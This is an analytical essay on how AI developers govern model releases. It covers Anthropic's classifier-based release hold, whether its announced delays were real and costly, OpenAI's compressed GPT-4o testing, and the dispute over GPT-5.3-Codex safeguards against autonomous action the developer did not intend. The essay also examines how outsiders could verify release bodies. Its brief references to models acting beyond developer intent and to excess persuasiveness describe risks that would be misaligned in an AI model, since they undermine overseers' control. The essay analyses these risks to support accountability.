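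The release hold does fairly well on the first question. Anthropic apparently had a standard for its classifiers that rises as models become more capable, and it found that the classifiers fell short. This is close to the paired thresholds that Stelling and colleagues recommended, which require stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. But Anthropic has not published the standard or the classifiers' scores, so it can end the hold whenever it decides that the classifiers are good enough. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra had the same weakness.

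Anthropic could have disclosed more without helping attackers, such as the names of the models, the date each hold began, the share of dangerous requests the classifiers must catch, and the share they caught. With those details, outsiders could check, when the models go on sale, whether the classifiers had improved or Anthropic had lowered the required share.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop developing AI altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely. thezvi objects that he doesn't explain how he would find this out. In February, Anthropic dropped its written pledge to pause. Amodei's statement now partly replaces that pledge, but it has no criterion and no named decision-maker.

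### Were the November delays real, and did they cost anything?

Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case against taking the announcement at face value. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts, and the company's own documents are the only source for both. Anthropic had also already disclosed the recent decision to delay pretraining by "more than a month" in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, where it listed the delay among the risks to investors.

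The prospectus partly addresses the complaint about dates. Investors and regulators can sue a company over a false statement in a prospectus, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic really did delay something. Anthropic also had little reason to invent the delay, since it described it as a drawback while trying to sell shares. But the passage is about pretraining, so it doesn't help verify the hold on releases.

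Embedded evaluators could do that. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so its staff may have seen the original schedule, but no evaluator appears to have publicly confirmed either delay. Amodei conceded in the same essay that Anthropic's long safety reports have a similar limit, because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report isn't necessarily complete.

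An easy improvement would be for Anthropic to give an evaluator its planned training and release dates every quarter. The evaluator could later confirm that a date had moved, and by how much, without revealing the schedule. A company could still cheat by submitting dates it never meant to keep, but it would have to start well before it knew which delays it wanted to announce. Employees are a weaker check. According to Nolan, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. These people would know if the company were inventing the moves, and some former employees have criticised it publicly.

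Sceptics also point out that Anthropic kept selling new products, launching Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. These launches aren't persuasive evidence that the release hold was fake, because a hold is supposed to stop only the models that fail. They are better evidence that the hold cost Anthropic little. Suppose a delayed model would have brought in $500 million a month, but customers accounting for four-fifths of that bought an existing Anthropic model instead. Each month of delay would then cost $100 million. The real figures aren't public, and the cost would rise sharply if a rival launched something better in the meantime.

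Anthropic's share price gives the sceptics only weak support. WPXI reports that the shares closed up 15.9% on 30 November, at $106.45, when they should have fallen if investors had thought that the delays would be expensive. But the rise has other possible explanations. Tech Trenches notes that MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy. It concludes that it can't tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and were already volatile, with the company's value going from $2 trillion on the first day to around $1.3 trillion. Investors had also been able to read about the pretraining delay for five weeks. If it was old news, as Tech Trenches complains, it can't explain much of the rise.

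Investors may also have liked the announcement, perhaps because they thought a careful company was less likely to have its models taken offline, as had happened in June, or that the regulation Amodei proposed would hurt smaller rivals more. If so, announcing a delay can be profitable, and shareholders would be less likely to resist a release body that wanted to delay a model. But a company would also have a reason to publicise delays that cost it little, so an announcement would be weaker evidence that it would accept an expensive delay.

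Tech Trenches lists several occasions on which Anthropic's warnings about AI came around the time of a product launch or a fundraising step, but admits that it can't prove the timing was deliberate. A rough count suggests that coincidence is enough to explain this autumn's timing, because an essay published on a random date would probably have been as close to such an event. The newsletter names four such events between 1 September and 30 November: two product launches, the public prospectus and the stock market listing. The listing and the November essay were 11 days apart, and about 77% of the days in that period were within 11 days of at least one of them.

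### Two releases that critics condemn

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was an early test of its safety framework, which was then five months old. In July, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for dangerous capabilities into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. Staff were invited to a launch party before the tests had finished. One person told the newspaper that OpenAI had basically failed at its own process. The company replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

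On the public evidence, GPT-4o met OpenAI's criterion for release. The ratings OpenAI published in August were medium or lower, which its framework allowed. The Wall Street Journal later reported that an analysis after the launch had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards permitted, but it's unclear how those standards related to the published ratings.

A bad result would have arrived days before a launch that everyone expected, when it was hardest to act on. The framework set a limit on risk but no minimum time for testing. It would have helped to bar the company from setting a launch date until the release body had seen the results. If that is too slow, the company could at least be required to wait two weeks between the final result and the launch.

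The dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex is about what a criterion meant. OpenAI released the model in February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own in ways its developer didn't intend, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group claimed that the release broke the law.

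OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It reads the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model combines a High level of cyber ability with long-range autonomy, meaning it can work independently for long periods. Indirect tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but Calvin replied that it did not look ambiguous to him.

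OpenAI's reading is possible, but the company treated the two kinds of doubt differently. It assumed that the model had reached the High level in cybersecurity, though it had no proof of this. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, yet it assumed that the model lacked this ability. The framework would have been clearer if it had placed the burden of proof on the developer in both cases, so that OpenAI needed either the safeguards or a convincing test.

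No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the claim. OpenAI published its narrower Frontier Governance Framework three months after the release. It may have promised less in that framework partly because of the accusation, though it has not linked the two. The disputed wording presumably remains in the older framework.

### Refusals that nobody hears about

These eight cases are not a representative sample. Companies can choose which of their delays to announce, and they tend to mention them when it helps. Zuckerberg brought up Muse in an argument about slowing down, and Amodei listed Anthropic's sacrifices in reply to a critic. Holds that would embarrass a company or reveal a weakness to attackers are more likely to stay secret. A company might also abandon a dangerous model so early that it never gets a name. The public usually learns about bad releases from a former employee or an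 outside group, as in the reported test of GPT-4 in India, and without such a source it can't tell a rushed launch from a careful one.

Counting public refusals is therefore a poor way to compare companies. A company that held back ten releases and announced one of those decisions would look the same as a company that held back one and announced it. The count also doesn't show how many dangerous models each company released.

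Even a complete count would be hard to interpret. A body that never refuses a model may be idle, or its requirements may keep bad proposals from reaching it. If engineers know that the body will reject a model without adequate filters, they will build the filters before they ask for approval. Suppose that an idle body never refuses anything, while an effective one refuses only 2% of the models it sees. The effective body would have a 78% chance of approving 12 models in a row. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should put the chance that the body is idle at only 56% after those 12 approvals. It would take 100 approvals in a row, or more than eight years at 12 models a year, to raise that to 88%.

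What happens before the final decision is more informative. An effective body should leave traces such as rejected drafts, requests for missing results, extra conditions and delayed launches. The most encouraging part of Kolter's testimony is therefore that OpenAI's committee caused delays by asking for data, since a committee that approved everything unread would not have asked for any. Evidence that the answers had changed a decision would be more encouraging still.

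An outside evaluator could also test the body directly. Airport authorities send staff through security with fake weapons to see whether the screeners notice. The evaluator could similarly give the release body a realistic report on an invented model, with one failed criterion buried in an appendix or one important test left out. Approval would show the public that the members weren't paying attention, before a real dangerous model came up for review.
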